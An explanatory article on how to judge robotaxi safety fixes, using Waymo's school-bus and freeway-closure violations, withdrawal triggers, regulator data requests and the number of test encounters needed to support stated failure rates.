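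Comparing two observers' records also gives an estimate of how many crossings both missed. Suppose the operator finds 20 crossings and the cameras record 15, with 12 on both lists. The cameras caught 12 of the operator's 20, or 60%. If they catch 60% of all crossings, their 15 imply a total of 25. The two lists together contain 23, leaving about two that both probably missed. The estimate is too low if the same conditions, such as fog, cause both to miss crossings.

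For each suspected violation, NHTSA asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before it and ending 30 seconds after, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions about other road users. Those data can show which of the six links failed.

### When to withdraw the machines

The operator and the boundary's owner should agree on when to withdraw the machines before service begins, while neither is under pressure to keep them running. Where people work behind the marker, one crossing should be enough to keep machines away from that kind of marker until someone finds the cause. A looser rule is reasonable for robot mowers on a large estate. If they average one harmless crossing a month, four or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months, so four is a sensible trigger for withdrawal.

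Withdrawal can be limited to certain hours or situations. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that the company should treat its cars as not validated to handle stopped school buses. The cars would then avoid bus routes and stops at those times as far as possible, and shut down safely if they still met a loading bus.

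Waymo kept driving while it worked on the fix, and all 12 citations that it linked to the fault came in the eight weeks before the update was complete. Avoiding the buses would have prevented most of those citations, but it would have meant losing about eight hours of service a day. If the company could have tracked the buses, it could have limited that loss to areas near bus routes.

The condition for returning cars to service matters as much as the condition for withdrawing them. In April 2026 Waymo required only operational changes before its cars returned to normal freeway driving. After the seven entries in May, it set the stricter condition of identifying and addressing the root causes. The autumn entries happened anyway, which suggests that the company either missed a cause or did not fully correct one.

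### What counts as proof of a correction

Waymo announced one fix for school buses and another for freeway closures, and violations occurred after both. Waymo reported completing "successful validation" before it installed the school-bus fix. The validation was not necessarily careless, because a test can confirm that one cause of violations is gone while another, such as a remote agent's wrong answer, remains.

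A convincing test starts with the old software. If engineers can't make it fail in a staged encounter, the new software's success there proves very little. Once they have reproduced the failure, they can show that the update removes it, then test other ways a car could pass the same marker. After that, they need enough encounters without a failure in supervised service, at enough different closures, to support a stated failure rate.

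That last step can take months. If the trained drivers on Waymo's freeway tests find 20 different closures a night, they would need about 150 nights to record the 2,995 closures without an entry that would support 99.9% reliability. Supporting 99% would take only 15 nights, but a 1% failure rate would still allow 30 entries in a season with 3,000 closures.

Regulators now ask for much of this evidence. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo about its tests, the measures it used to judge them and the cause of each violation. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

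California's DMV also wants evidence before it lifts the freeway ban, but its public statements don't specify a failure rate or a number of closures. Koopman wants Waymo to prove to school districts that it has completely solved the school-bus problem. No finite test can prove that. A published number would be fairer to the company and give road crews something to check.

### The missing number of encounters

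Crash statistics show why the number of encounters matters. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times calculated from federal data that the crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). That calculation was possible because the mileage is available. The public can't calculate a similar failure rate for closures and school buses, because some of the failures are made public but almost none of the encounters are.

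NHTSA's letter did require Waymo to report how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. In a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the agency asked how often each car had driven through a school zone. The space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA's public filing on its latest school-bus inquiry also withholds the total number of failures.

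The best public clue is still Waymo's claim, quoted in Education Week (2026), of thousands of school bus encounters a week. At the 2,000 a week assumed earlier, the cars would have had 40,000 encounters in the about 20 school weeks between April and early November, when Waymo says it received no citations. If there were also no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3 in 40,000, or about one in 13,000, compared with one in 1,200 the previous autumn.

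That improvement doesn't depend on the guess of 2,000. At the old rate of twelve citations in seven weeks, the cars would have received about 34 in 20 weeks, so a fall to zero is very unlikely to be luck if they met at least as many buses. The guess does affect the bound of one in 13,000. That bound also depends on every violation leading to a citation, which is doubtful outside districts with cameras on their buses.

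A school district could estimate for itself how often Waymos fail to stop for its buses. The cameras on Austin's buses capture vehicles that fail to stop. If staff also counted the Waymos that did stop for a random sample of 50 buses over a few weeks, they could estimate the total number of encounters across the district and divide its recorded Waymo violations by that total.
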